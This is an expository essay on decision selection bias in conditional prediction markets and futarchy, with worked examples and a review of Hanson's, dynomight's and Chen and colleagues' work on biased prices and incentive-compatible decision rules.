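# Decision selection bias: why conditional prediction markets may not reveal causal effects

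## What a conditional market measures when people make the decision

In a prediction market, people trade contracts whose payoff depends on an uncertain event. When a contract that pays $1 if carbon dioxide emissions rise over the next ten years trades at 80 cents, people usually infer that traders put the chance of a rise at about 80%. In a conditional prediction market, the bets count only if a stated condition is met, and otherwise everyone gets their money back. The condition is often a decision, such as signing a treaty or firing a chief executive. The economist Robin Hanson proposed running one such market for each available action and comparing the prices, which he calls a decision market. In *My Best Idea* (2026), he dates his first posting of the idea to 25 April 1996. The market is advisory if people may consult the prices but remain free to ignore them. Under futarchy, which Hanson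 also proposed, a government would instead adopt the policies that traders expect to raise an agreed measure of national welfare.

A conditional price reflects what traders expect to see if they learn that somebody has made the decision. All these uses assume that it forecasts what the decision would cause, which can be quite different. Hanson calls this gap decision selection bias. It is easiest to see in advisory markets, where people make the decision.

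### The contract and its refund

Take a firm whose shares will be worth Y dollars next year, and a contract that pays Y if the board fires the CEO this month. A trader buys it at price p. If the board fires the CEO, the trader makes Y − p. If the board keeps the CEO, the exchange returns p and the trader makes nothing. The expected profit is therefore

P(fire) × (E[Y | fire] − p),

where E[Y | fire] is the average of Y over the cases in which the board does fire. The probability of firing scales the stakes, but it cannot change the sign. A risk-neutral trader, meaning one who cares only about average profit, buys below E[Y | fire] and sells above it, and competition among such traders pushes the price there (leaving aside fees and the interest lost on tied-up money). For any action a, the break-even price is E[Y | A=a], the conditional estimate.

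*Conditional Markets*, a 2002 set of slides by Hanson, shows how a market can refund conditional bets without a special rule. An exchange splits $1 into two tickets, one that pays $1 if American troops move and one that pays $1 if they stay. A trader who wants to bet on war keeps the second ticket and swaps some of the first for tickets that pay $1 if troops move and war follows. If the troops stay, the ticket the trader kept pays back the whole dollar. The exchange rate in the swap is the probability of war given a troop movement.

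Someone choosing an action instead needs the causal estimate E[Y | do(A=a)]. In causal inference, "do" means that someone imposes the action regardless of circumstances. *Futarchy's fundamental flaw* (2025), by the pseudonymous blogger dynomight, illustrates the difference with vitamin D. People with high levels of it are only about 56% as likely to die in a given year as people with low levels, but they are also thinner, richer and less likely to smoke. Randomized trials suggest that the vitamin may lower the risk a little. A bettor pricing a contract on whether a stranger will die should use the 56% figure, while a person deciding whether to take the pills needs the effect estimated in the trials.

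### A board that knows more than the traders

Suppose the firm's shares will be worth 120 in good times and 80 in bad times, and that firing the CEO adds 5 in either case. Good and bad times are equally likely. The board knows which is coming, but traders do not. The board fires the CEO with probability 0.9 in bad times and 0.1 in good times.

| | CEO fired | CEO kept |
|---|---|---|
| Value in good times | 125 | 120 |
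| Value in bad times | 85 | 80 |
| Causal estimate | 105 | 100 |
| Conditional price | 89 | 116 |

Nine in ten firings happen in bad times, so the "fired" contract is worth 0.9 × 85 + 0.1 × 125 = 89. Nine in ten retentions happen in good times, so the "kept" contract is worth 0.9 × 120 + 0.1 × 80 = 116. A shareholder comparing the two prices would keep the CEO, even though firing helps in both good and bad times.

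The traders have made no mistake. A trader who paid the causal estimate of 105 for the "fired" contract would lose 16 on average whenever the bets counted. Firing adds 5 points, but it is also evidence of bad times. The probability of good times is 0.9 if the board keeps and 0.1 if it fires, and good times are worth 40 points more, so this evidence lowers the "fired" price by 32 relative to the "kept" price and leaves a 27-point gap in favour of keeping. Even a board only slightly more likely to fire in bad times than in good can produce a gap in that direction. If it fires with probability q in bad times and 1 − q in good, the "fired" price minus the "kept" price is 5 − 40(2q − 1), which is negative once q exceeds 0.5625.

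The conditional and causal estimates agree when the decision is independent of the potential outcomes (what the shares would be worth under each action), given what traders know when they set the price. If the traders in the example also knew whether times were good or bad, they would price the contracts at 125 and 120, or at 85 and 80, and the difference would be the correct 5. If the board knew but decided by tossing a coin, the prices would be 105 and 100, which also differ by 5. The board's private knowledge also does not bias the estimates if it is unrelated to the share price, as when a board fires over a personal quarrel that has no bearing on the business.

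Hanson accepts this. In his blog post *Decision Selection Bias*, he writes that the estimates differ only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. The board need not have that information while the market is trading. In *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, he describes the problem as a sequence in which traders set a price, information arrives, and somebody then uses it to decide. Traders who expect this will account for it in their prices beforehand.

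### Reverse causation and confounding

A decision can be evidence about the outcome in two ways, and dynomight's 2022 post *Prediction market does not imply causation* gives an example of each. In the first, traders think emissions are more likely to rise if an imaginary climate treaty becomes law than if it does not. The treaty might backfire. But it could also have no effect, and rising emissions might frighten voters into demanding it, which would be reverse causation because the outcome leads to the decision.

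The second case was a real market, though traders staked internet points rather than money. In 2022, it implied an 18% chance that someone would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone over Ukraine. Related markets implied a 5.4% chance if NATO did not. The obvious interpretation is that NATO and Russian planes would clash and the conflict would escalate, and dynomight thinks this is probably right. But the same prices could appear even if the no-fly zone itself added no risk, because outsiders do not know how aggressive NATO's leaders are. Declaring a no-fly zone would reveal that they are aggressive, and aggressive leaders might also send tanks, which could lead to a nuclear exchange. Their aggressiveness would then be a confounder, a factor that influences both the decision and the outcome.

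Fixing the order of events rules out reverse causation. If traders bet on a company's share price two years from now, conditional on the board firing the CEO within the next month, the later price cannot have caused the earlier firing. A confounder can still bias the prices because it acts before both the decision and the outcome. dynomight gives the example of a bad CEO at a company that a billionaire has just bought. The billionaire is rumoured to hate the CEO and to be planning to fire them and then wreck the company out of spite. A firing would confirm the rumour, so the "fired" price is low and the bad CEO looks good. In the worked example, too, confounding remains even though the board acts a year before the shares pay off. The same can happen with the treaty if legislators sign it because scientists already foresee rising emissions, since the evidence behind the forecast is then a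 confounder.

Markets on the 2004 American presidential election had the same difficulty with real money at stake. *Five Open Questions About Prediction Markets* (Wolfers and Zitzewitz, 2006) uses closing prices for 29 January from the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by academics. The prices implied that the Democrats would win about 55% of the two-party vote if they nominated John Edwards, 50% with John Kerry and 46% with Howard Dean. This didn't show that the party should pick Edwards, who was behind in the delegate count and had about a 15% chance of the nomination. To win it, he would probably have needed a very good campaign or a swing in public sympathy towards his message, and either would also have helped him in November. The 55% was therefore an estimate of the vote share if Edwards came back to win the nomination, not if the party chose him because of the price.

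Nobody can measure how far off the Edwards figure was, since he lost. A related case gives some idea of how large such an error can be, though it concerns how two prices moved together over time and involves no refunds. During 2004 the American stock market rose and fell with the price of a contract on George W. Bush's re-election, closely enough for some commentators to infer that his victory would raise share prices by about 20%. Bad economic news had been lowering both prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz examined price movements on election night, when almost all the news was about who had won, and these implied an effect of 2.5 to 4 percentage points.

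### From Hanson's slides to dynomight's post

Hanson had identified this problem by October 1999, when he gave a talk at George Mason University under the same title as an article he published that year, "Decision Markets." One slide from the talk, *Decision Markets* (1999), is headed "Trouble: More-Informed Decider" and has the diagram he still uses. The 2002 slides name the problem and define it: if traders think that deciders will use information the traders lack, the advice in the prices may contradict what the traders know. They also connect it with Newcomb's problem, a puzzle in decision theory about a choice that is evidence of something it cannot affect. Two of Hanson's 2006 papers, one on markets in terrorism risk and the other on policy advice, discuss the bias and ways to avoid it, chiefly letting insiders trade and announcing when the decision will be made.

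*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, illustrates the problem with a small example. American voters must choose between Hillary Clinton and Jeb Bush, and want to know whether their choice affects the chance of a North Korean nuclear attack. The example assumes seven equally likely scenarios, and that the choice makes no difference in any of them. An attack happens in two of the seven, so the causal estimate is 2/7 for either candidate. But Clinton wins in three scenarios, one of which has an attack, and Bush wins in four, one of which has an attack. The conditional estimates are therefore 1/3 for Clinton and 1/4 for Bush, and voters who relied on them would elect Bush even though doing so wouldn't reduce the risk. The confounder is whether Kim Jong-un stays in power. He does in four of the scenarios, including both with an attack, and Clinton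 wins two of those four but only one of the other three.

Anders_H meant the example to show that the problem can arise even when no party knows more than another, since everyone agrees on the seven states and their probabilities. A commenter asked when people learn whether Kim has fallen. If they know before the election, the market can take it into account, and the difference between the candidates vanishes. The answer was that trading comes first, followed by the event that settles Kim's fate, the election, and the outcome. So nobody has this information while trading, but it arrives before the decision, as in Hanson's sequence.

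The argument was already more than twenty years old in 2022, when dynomight compared conditional markets to observational studies. In 2025, the blogger credited Anders_H with the first fully general statement of the argument that they knew of. People still disagreed about how often the bias does harm.

### Hanson's oval

Hanson's diagram plots the value of a company's stock if the board dumps the CEO against its value if the board keeps the CEO. Traders know only that the true pair of values lies somewhere inside an oval, with every point equally likely. Their best estimate is the oval's centre, which Hanson calls the true centre. The board will see the exact point and take whichever action is worth more there. Traders therefore price the "dump" contract at the average dump value over only the part of the oval where dumping is better, and the "keep" contract at the average keep value over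 the rest. Together, the two prices give the "apparent centre". In Hanson's diagram, the apparent centre favours keeping the CEO even though the true centre favours dumping.

He drew it as a worst case, with a decision based on the exact point and a correlation chosen to cause trouble. He drew many ovals with other correlations beside it, and concluded from them that the problem is "rare overall". The 2002 slide has the milder heading "Problem Seems Uncommon".

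Replacing the oval with a joint normal distribution, the two-dimensional bell curve, shows what makes a case harmful. If the dump value and the keep value are equally uncertain, a perfectly informed board's choice raises both prices above the causal estimates but never reverses their order. Reversal requires one action's value to be more uncertain than the other's, and the selection then usually favors the more uncertain action. For example, suppose dumping the CEO is worth 101 for certain, and keeping them is worth 80 or 120 with equal chance. The causal estimates are 101 for dumping and 100 for keeping. But the board keeps the CEO only when that is worth 120, so the prices are 101 and 120, and the order is reversed. Harm is therefore rare if rival actions are about equally uncertain or far apart in average value. That may hold for two predictable candidates for the same job, but it is a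 poor description of a choice between the status quo and an untried reform, and the oval diagrams can't show how common such choices are.

The diagram also assumes that the board uses its knowledge to pick the action that is better for the stock, and this seems to me the bigger restriction on Hanson's claim.

The board in the worked example does not maximise the share price. Its two possible points, (125, 120) and (85, 80), both lie on the side where firing is better, so a board that maximised the price would fire every time. This one fires when times are bad, as boards under pressure from shareholders may well do. Hanson's ovals cover only the errors that arise when well-informed people choose well, so his diagram leaves out this board, the spiteful billionaire and the frightened voters who demand a treaty that does nothing.

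### The Ford markets

Field evidence is scarce, and the case that looks most promising, the "features markets" Ford ran in 2010, turns out not to provide it. Employees bet on whether possible car features, such as an in-car vacuum cleaner, would reach a set level of interest in a focus group at a given price. Cowgill and Zitzewitz (2013), in *Corporate Prediction Markets*, analysed 48 of these markets, with almost 6,000 trades. Every contract started at 0.5 and paid 1 if the feature reached the threshold.

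Traders overpaid substantially for contracts priced below about 70 on a scale of 100. Across all trades, contracts ended up worth about 11 points less than their buyers had paid. Prices for the most popular features were close to right, but features with mixed support among employees seem never to have reached the threshold. Cowgill and Zitzewitz first suspected that thin trading had left prices stuck near their starting value, but the pattern persisted when they looked only at trades after the 25th, 50th or 100th in each contract.

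They attribute it to optimism, though at Ford they could not separate optimism from a preference for buying over selling. They also note that their data cover only the market's first 15 days, before Ford changed the format, so traders had little time to learn. Ford's sales markets, which shared some of the same traders, did improve over time.

A later commentator has conjectured that decision selection bias caused the overpricing, because traders bid freely on doubtful features when they expected their money back if Ford dropped them. The design makes this hard to believe. Ford eventually showed every feature to a focus group, so it never unwound a trade, and the contracts were unconditional forecasts. The conjecture could hold only if traders wrongly expected refunds, and Cowgill and Zitzewitz don't report that they did.

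## Whether the bias disappears when the market makes the decision

In most of the cases so far, the decision-maker knew or wanted something that traders could only guess at. If a board promises to fire the CEO whenever the "fired" contract closes at the higher price, and keeps its promise, its private knowledge and grudges no longer affect the decision. In *Decision Selection Bias*, Hanson therefore advises organisations to "make sure the market directly decides". Even *Prediction Markets are Confounded* concedes that this would work in theory if the government committed itself absolutely to the market's choice. Its remaining objections are the practical ones that such a government could pursue only one measure of success, and that the exchange would have to reverse trades after some winners had withdrawn their money.

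The reasoning behind this hope is simple. Let Q stand for the closing prices, and suppose that the action depends on nothing else. Anyone who has seen Q can work out which action will follow, so learning the action tells them nothing more about the world. For the action a that Q selects,

E[Y | A=a, Q] = E[Y | do(A=a), Q],

provided that the prices affect the outcome only through the decision. Outside information can reach the decision only by way of the closing price, so it can't act as a hidden confounder.

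But the equation describes someone who already knows the closing price. Traders buy before the market closes, and the closing price determines whether their bets count.

### The scanned coin

dynomight's 2025 objection starts from this difference in timing. Suppose a contract pays $1 if a coin lands heads, and nobody knows the coin's bias b, its probability of heads. A trader thinks b is equally likely to be 0.2, 0.4 or 0.6. If the seller is certain to flip the coin, the contract is worth the average, 40 cents.

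Now suppose that after the sale a scanner measures b, and the seller flips the coin only if b is above 0.5. Otherwise the trader gets a refund. As with the contract on the CEO, the break-even price is the average over the cases in which the bet counts, E[b | b > 0.5]. Only a bias of 0.6 meets this condition, so the contract is worth 60 cents. No private motive affects the decision, and everyone knows the rule. The price still rises by half, because the bet counts only when the coin has the higher bias.

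dynomight's post has a different formula, the average of b or 0.5, whichever is larger, which comes to 53 cents here. A commenter objected that this can't be right. It implies that someone who pays 30 cents for a coin known to land heads 30% of the time gains 20 cents, when in fact the seller never flips that coin and simply returns the 30 cents. The formula fixes every refund at 50 cents instead of the price paid. Correcting it strengthens dynomight's argument, since the distortion grows from 13 cents to 20.

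In the last version, the market replaces the scanner, and the seller flips the coin if the contract closes above 50 cents. Other people's bids then work like a less accurate scan. In this version too, dynomight expects a trader to pay more than 40 cents, but probably less than 50.

### Two coins

Refunds can raise some prices more than others and so change their order, as dynomight's two-coin case shows. This means a decision maker can't safely pick the option with the highest price. Coin A lands heads 60% of the time. There is a 59% chance that coin B always lands heads and a 41% chance that it always lands tails. Someone who wants heads and knows only these probabilities should choose coin A. When trading closes, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price and cancels the bets on the other.

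A contract on A is worth 60 cents, because nothing anyone learns about B changes A's chances. For B, let M be the price, and let c be the chance that the organiser cancels the B bets if B is a tails coin. Assume that the bets always count if B is a heads coin. A buyer gains 1 − M with probability 0.59 and loses M with probability 0.41 × (1 − c). Setting the expected gain equal to the expected loss gives

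0.59 × (1 − M) = 0.41 × (1 − c) × M, and so M = 0.59 / (1 − 0.41c).

Let c be the chance that trades are cancelled if B is a tails coin. If the market never finds out what B is, c is zero and B is worth 59 cents. B is worth 74 cents if c is 50%, and a dollar if cancellation is certain. B is worth more than A once c exceeds about 4%, so traders will price B above A even if they have only a little confidence that the market will find out what B is in time.

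### Bailey's market

In 2025, Bolton Bailey ran this case as a real market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Hanson reproduces the rules. Bailey would use the coins just described and reveal the nature of coin B 24 hours before closing. After closing, he would flip the coin with the higher price, pay $1 per contract if it landed heads, and cancel the other market.

Traders had bid B up to about 90 cents well before the reveal, according to *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*, an article from the site's newsletter. Another user opened derivative markets on the two coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained. In the formula, a price of 90 cents implies a c of 84%. Because the reveal was guaranteed, c should have been close to 100% and the price close to a dollar. Traders may have doubted that the market would react properly to the reveal,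 or may not have wanted to tie up their play money for the last few cents.

The price before the reveal shows that people who knew the odds of both coins paid far more for the coin with the lower chance of heads because the refund gave them an incentive to do so. But this was a single trial, dynomight had already published the reasoning, and the scheduled reveal made the option value of a B contract unusually easy to see. Traders in an ordinary policy market might be less likely to notice that value, or might disagree about what they would learn.

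The newsletter article calls the set-up artificial and compares the problem to gerrymandering, a real defect of elections that does not discredit elections themselves. It argues that real traders never know the exact odds. That doesn't help futarchy much, because the bias comes from uncertainty that later news will reduce, and real policies have plenty of that. The article also argues that a revelation about one option is rarely scheduled before the market closes, although scheduled news such as economic statistics and trial results is common. Finally, it suggests replacing a single self-resolving market with a council pledged to follow several markets. This would bring back the human decision maker that the binding price was meant to remove.

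Manifold users also ran a contest that futarchy won. In each round of rock paper scissors, a user called Tumbles committed to a move, and the site's traders then bet on which reply would help them win the best-of-seven match. The traders played the reply with the highest closing price. They won 4–3, though Tumbles could also bet until 12 hours before each round ended. The article expresses doubt that this was a meaningful test, and luck would often produce a one-game margin in a guessing game.

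### The trader who tips the balance

By the time Bailey's market closed, everyone knew what coin B was and the prices were right. Defenders of futarchy could reply that only the closing price matters, since the decision is based on it alone. Nate Soares, who has written on decision theory, made a version of this reply in the comments on dynomight's post.

Suppose you accidentally bid the first coin's price up from 40 cents to 51 cents five minutes before closing, while still believing that it lands heads 40% of the time. Soares says it would be madness to conclude from the price being above 50 that somebody must have discovered a better coin. You moved the price yourself, so you should sell. More generally, a trader whose own bid would give an option the highest price can't treat its activation as evidence of what other people know. That trader should pay only what the option is worth if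 somebody carries it out.

Soares also describes a market on cancer treatments in which one option is to cut off the patient's left leg. There is perhaps a 1% chance that the scans will show this to be the best treatment. Speculators can safely bid the contract up while it has no chance of winning, because they will get their money back unless the scans favour it. Once it comes close to winning without any such scan, they should sell. On this view, the market can still put the best option first even when the prices of unlikely options are far too high.

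dynomight accepts part of this. A trader who knows that theirs is the last bid also knows the closing price, and has every reason to bid honestly. But if honesty pays only at the very end, people may hold back until the last second, and a market in which everyone waits is a poor way of pooling what they know.

Soares also implicitly assumes that no news arrives between the bid and the decision. One of dynomight's later variants drops this assumption. Every day the organiser draws a whole number from 1 to 30. On a 1, the market closes at once and the organiser flips the leading coin. On a 2, the organiser reveals the nature of coin B. On any other number, nothing happens. Closing and revelation are equally likely to come first, so c is one half, and B trades at 74 cents until one of them happens.

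Suppose a trader can put B in the lead by paying 61 cents and knows that nobody has learned anything about it. If the market closes before the reveal, the trader loses 2 cents on average. If the reveal comes first, the trader gains 39 cents when B is a heads coin and gets a refund when it isn't, for an average gain of 23 cents. The two cases are equally likely, so the bid earns about 10 cents on average, even though the bid itself puts B in the lead. Half the time, the market will then close with the wrong coin in the lead.

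With these coins, the loss from this mistake is only one percentage point, but it can be much larger. If B had a 45% chance of being the heads coin, it would trade at 62 cents under the same rules and would still beat coin A.

### News between the price and the decision

Hanson agrees that both markets give badly biased prices, and that in the second the bias can last until the decision. He calculates prices for each. Even after he allows for A sometimes closing higher in the random-closing market, B's price stays well above 59 cents. He disputes the diagnosis, however. Both cases follow his sequence of price, information and decision, which he thinks practical designs can avoid.

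For a decision that might come at any time, he proposes a separate market just before each possible moment of decision, with three options: coin A, coin B, or wait. This works because it separates flipping B now, without knowing what it is, from flipping B later if the news is good. The original B contract combines the two. In the new market, a bet on B counts only if the organiser flips B at that moment, so it is worth 59 cents, against 60 for A. If the organiser is free to wait for the reveal, and then flips B if it is a heads coin and A otherwise, the chance of heads is 0.59 + 0.41 × 0.60, so a bet on waiting is worth about 84 cents. If a forced closing is equally likely to come before the reveal, and the organiser would then flip A, the bet is worth about 72 cents. In both cases, waiting is correctly priced above either coin.

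This fix requires many markets. In the random-closing game, something happens every fifteen days on average, so the organiser would need about fifteen rounds of trading and would cancel most of the bets in each. The draws at least follow a daily schedule, but a board that might have to act on a scandal at an hour's notice has no schedule and would need a market ready for every hour.

In another of dynomight's variants, different traders hold private bits of information, which is harder to deal with because no announcement marks when news arrives. Suppose twenty traders each hold a secret bit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, and coin B's chance of heads is 49% plus one percentage point for every 1. B's average chance of heads is again 59%. If trading will eventually reveal all twenty bits, the organiser will flip B only when there are at least twelve 1s, and in those cases its chance of heads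 averages about 62%. The early price of B is therefore about 62 cents, above coin A's price.

If all the bits have reached the price by closing time, B trades at its true chance of heads and the market picks the right coin. If nobody has traded on them, Soares's argument applies, and B should fall back to 59 cents as the deadline approaches. The difficult case is in between, when people hold their bits back and submit orders in the same final instant, so that each order is a bet on what the others know. A "wait" option can't fully separate the price from the news here, because the news arrives in the trades that set the price. Following Hanson's advice to let informed people trade and to make the time of decision clear should shrink this error, but does not guarantee that they will trade early enough.

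### The Bronze Bull

In the coin example, the hidden information comes from outside the market. In January 2026, the commentator who blamed decision selection bias for Ford's overpricing argued on LessWrong that a binding market can also create its own confounder. The post imagines a proposal to spend half a billion dollars on a giant bronze bull in Times Square as a monument to prosperity. The statue would slightly reduce national welfare. But if traders believe that the market will approve the statue only when the economy is strong, the "approve" contract pays off mostly in good times, so its price rises.

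Let W_G and W_B be welfare in good and bad times, and let τ be the effect of the statue itself, which for simplicity is the same in both. The gap between the "approve" and "reject" prices is then

(W_G − W_B) × [P(good | approve) − P(good | reject)] + τ.

The first term is the policy's signalling value and the second is its effect. Suppose good and bad times are equally likely, welfare is 120 in good times and 80 in bad, and the market approves the statue with probability 0.75 in good times and 0.25 in bad. The signalling value is then 40 × 0.5 = 20. If the statue lowers welfare by 5, the "approve" contract is worth 105 and the "reject" contract 90, so the market approves the statue. Conversely, a bailout might add 5 to welfare, but if approval is a sign that a crisis is coming and the signalling value is −20, the market rejects it.

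The essay calls the shared belief a superstition and argues that it would sustain itself. If approval goes with good times, a trader with good news about the economy can put all their money into the "approve" contract instead of dividing it between two contracts, one of which will be refunded. Economists call an outcome that holds only because everyone expects it to a "sunspot equilibrium". On this account, such an equilibrium would be the normal result of futarchy, and the problem would be worst when traders are most uncertain about the economy.

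The algebra is correct, but it assumes that approval is linked to good times. When adoption depends only on a public closing price, that link has to last through the final minutes of trading, and there is good reason to think it wouldn't.

Suppose closing time is near and all traders share the same news, which puts the chance of good times at 75%. Average welfare would be 105 if the statue is approved and 110 if it is rejected. The statue can win only if the "reject" contract stays below the "approve" contract. But anyone who buys "reject" at 100 gets a refund if the statue wins, and holds something worth 110 on average if it doesn't. On average, the buyer can't lose and the seller can't gain, so competition should push "reject" to 110 and defeat the statue. If the news had been bad, with a 25% chance of good times, the two options would be worth 85 and 90, and the statue would lose again.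 Approval therefore no longer goes with good times, and the superstition has no basis.

One reply, already in the essay, is that a trader who priced only the causal effect would lose money by overpaying for "reject" contracts, which count only in bad times. That is true of a trader who buys before the news arrives, if the market later approves the statue in good times, but not of one who buys at the end and already knows everything the closing price could reveal.

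Futarchy could still build the Bronze Bull. A small trader who can't alone raise the price of "reject" enough for it to win only gets a refund, and loses interest on the money. If everyone reasons this way, the losing contract can stay underpriced. Private information at closing would also help the superstition persist, as it does in the secret bits example. These are reasons to worry about thin trading and last-minute orders, but they fall well short of showing that futarchy would normally build the bull, and nobody has yet observed a market that did.

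A more ordinary problem arises when a policy's effect depends on the state of the economy. Suppose a stimulus would raise welfare from 80 to 90 in bad times and lower it from 120 to 110 in good times, and that traders will learn which is coming before the market closes. A binding market will rightly adopt the stimulus only in bad times. Before traders learn this, the "approve" contract is worth 90, because approval will happen only in bad times, and the "reject" contract is worth 120, because rejection will happen only in good times. Anyone who took those early prices as advice would reject the stimulus even in bad times, when the closing prices would be 90 for "approve" and 80 for "reject".

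### Evidential decision theory

Caspar Oesterheld argued in 2017 that futarchy implements evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that would be the best news about the outcome, whereas causal decision theory recommends the action with the best effects. The two disagree in Newcomb's problem, where someone can take a closed box alone or take it along with an open box containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box only if it foresaw that the chooser would take that box alone. Causal decision theory recommends taking both boxes, since their contents can no longer change. But a bet on "take both" counts only if the market's decision is to take both, and the predictor has then probably foreseen this and left the closed box empty. That contract therefore trades near $1,000 and "take one" near $1 million, so futarchy selects one box. Making the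 price binding doesn't change this, because the predictor is forecasting the market's decision.

dynomight lists Oesterheld's post among earlier discussions of "the same (similar?) point", but presents the problem as one of incentives, in which traders have reason not to bid what they believe. The coin cases support keeping the two apart. Someone who had to choose a coin before the reveal would expect heads 60% of the time from A and 59% from B, and both decision theories would recommend A. Coin B traded at 90 cents because its price referred to a later choice, made by people who would by then know which kind of coin it was.

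## Why traders may gain by misreporting, and what honest incentives require

The wrong prices discussed so far arose because information was still to come, or because the decision-maker had information that traders lacked. A second problem remains even when traders know the exact causal effect of every action and no news is coming. A market can check forecasts only for the action taken, so a trader who corrects the price of an action that isn't chosen earns nothing for it, and may earn more by getting that action chosen.

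Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm gave an example in *Decision Rules and Decision Markets* (2010). An organisation will take whichever of two actions has the higher price. A trader knows that action A succeeds with probability 0.80 and action B with probability 0.75. The market prices A correctly at 0.80 but B at only 0.20. An automated market maker sells contracts that pay $1 if an action succeeds, and the price rises in proportion to the amount bought. Suppose that buying a tenth of a contract raises the price by 0.10.

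An honest trader would buy B until its price reached 0.75, but A would still win and the market maker would refund the purchase. Suppose the trader instead keeps buying until B's price is just above 0.80. This takes 0.6 of a contract at an average price of 0.50, which costs 0.30. The organisation now takes B, so the trader's holding is worth 0.6 × 0.75 = 0.45 on average, for an average profit of 0.15. A later trader who also knows the truth gains nothing by selling B back down to 0.75, because A would then win and the market maker would cancel the sale.

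Soares argued that nobody should bid an option into the lead for more than it is worth. That holds for a trader with no other bets that depend on the decision. Here, the last part of the purchase, from 0.75 to 0.80, loses about 0.001, but it makes the earlier, cheaper purchases count, and they are worth about 0.151 more than they cost.

### Talking down the better candidate

A trader can also get an action chosen by lowering the price of a rival action. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a project manager choosing between two developers. Market prices imply a 60% chance that A would finish on time and an 80% chance that B would, while an expert believes the true figures are 70% and 80%. If the expert is honest, the manager hires B and the expert earns nothing for the better forecast of A. The expert can instead pretend that B is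 incompetent and push B's price below 70%. The manager then hires A, the expert profits from the forecast of A, and the exchange refunds the false bets on B, so they cost the expert nothing.

This lie is safest for whoever trades last, since another informed trader could buy B back up at a profit. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, a 2014 article by the same team, therefore gives an example in which the last expert lies. A company must invest in solar or wind power. The market puts the chance of making a profit at two thirds for solar and two fifths for wind, but the expert knows that solar's chance is only one third. Reporting this would save the company from a bad investment and earn the expert nothing. If the expert also claims that wind is hopeless, the company invests in solar, and the expert is paid for forecasting that solar would probably lose money.

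### Dividing the score by the probability

Chen and colleagues found a way to remove the incentive to lie. Their method starts from a scoring rule, a formula that sets a forecaster's pay based on the forecast and the outcome. A rule is strictly proper if only an honest forecast maximises expected pay. Under one such rule, a forecaster loses $500 times the squared error, counting a success as 1 and a failure as 0. In a market, each expert receives their own forecast's score minus the previous forecast's score. With this rule, an expert who corrects a price that is 10 percentage points off earns $5 on average, and one who moves a correct price 11 points away loses $6.05 on average.

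After the market closes, the manager uses the final forecasts to set a probability d of hiring each developer, and then draws one at random with those probabilities. The manager scores the forecasts for the developer hired in the usual way, but divides the result by that developer's d. If s_a is the expected ordinary score for the forecast about action a, the expert's total expected pay is

Σ d_a × (s_a / d_a) = Σ s_a.

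Each score is divided by the probability of that hire. If the manager hires the leading candidate with probability 0.95 and the other with probability 0.05, the leading candidate's score counts about 1.05 times and the other's counts 20 times. This cancels the effect of the hiring probabilities on the expert's expected earnings, which are the same as if the manager could hire both candidates and see how each one did. The expert therefore can't expect to gain by changing the decision.

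Applying the $500 rule to the hiring example gives the expert's expected pay under three designs:

| | Honest report | B talked down to 69% |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds, leader always hired | $0 | $5.00 |
| Refunds, leader hired 95% of the time | $0.25 | $4.45 |
| Weighted scores, leader hired 95% of the time | $5.00 | −$1.05 |

Othman and Sandholm said that adding a small chance of a random action does not solve the problem. The middle row shows that this is true with ordinary refunds, so their remark is consistent with this result. The expert still earns far more by lying, because the good forecast of A counts 95% of the time after the lie and only 5% of the time without it. The weights remove this difference. They also make the expert's loss from the lie about B twenty times larger in the 5% of cases where the manager hires B anyway.

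The same weights would bring coin B's price back to 59 cents. If B turned out to be a tails coin, the organiser would rarely flip it, but when it was flipped, the bets would count twenty times. The weighting works only if the draw depends on nothing except the closing prices.

The result applies to risk-neutral experts who consider only the pay for their current forecast. Someone who trades several times may still profit by misleading others early and correcting them later. Ordinary prediction markets have this weakness too, although under certain conditions their prices still end up reflecting everyone's information. Chen and colleagues can extend that finding about prices to decision markets only if an expert's evidence about one action is unrelated to the other actions. Evidence about the state of the economy doesn't meet this condition, because the economy would affect most policies at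 once.

### Why every action needs a chance

A decision rule has full support if it gives every available action a probability above zero. Chen and colleagues prove that no scoring formula can make a decision market strictly proper unless the decision rule has full support. Suppose that, for some set of final forecasts, the manager will never hire B, and that two experts agree about A but disagree about B. Whatever either expert reports, B's performance can't affect their pay, because nobody will observe it. Both therefore expect the same pay from any given report, so the same reports are best for both. But strict properness requires each expert's own belief to be their only best report, which is impossible here because their beliefs differ.

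Othman and Sandholm had already shown that no market can guarantee honest forecasts if the decision maker always takes the action with the best forecast. The 2011 theorem extends this to every decision rule that sometimes gives an action no chance of being chosen. It doesn't apply to payment rules that are merely proper, where honesty is one of several best reports. Paying every expert a flat $5 is proper in this sense, but gives them no reason to be accurate.

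### Budgets and broken promises

In an ordinary prediction market with this kind of scoring, the sponsor's largest possible loss doesn't grow with the number of experts. Each payment is the difference between one forecast's score and the previous one's, so the total is the final score minus the opening score. Dividing each payment by d makes that total 1/d times as large. Suppose B's price opens at 80% and experts push it down to zero. If the manager hires B anyway and B finishes late, the manager owes $320 under the unweighted $500 rule, $6,400 if d is 0.05, and $320,000 if d is 0.001. The loss has no upper limit if a decision rule can make the probability of some action arbitrarily small.

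The average bill doesn't depend on d, so a risk-neutral sponsor should take the best action as often as the budget allows. Chen and colleagues call the rule that does this "approx-max". For each action, the lowest affordable probability is the largest possible unweighted payment divided by the budget. The rule gives the remaining probability to the best action. With a budget of $8,000, the manager would have to hire B, the clearly worse candidate, 4% of the time, since 320/8,000 = 0.04. A budget of $32,000 would cut this to 1%. If the minimum probabilities add up to more than one, the budget is too small for any such rule.

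Traders also face large swings in their payoffs and may have to put down large deposits to cover possible losses. In *Securities Based Decision Markets* (Wang and Pfeiffer, 2021), people trade securities instead of reporting probabilities. Their expected payoffs are the same as under the scoring version, but the distribution of actual payoffs can differ. *Implementing Securities Based Decision Markets with Stochastic Decision Rules* (Wang, 2020) describes insurance that would move the sponsor's risk to a third party. Both proposals still require the decision maker to take bad actions some of the time.

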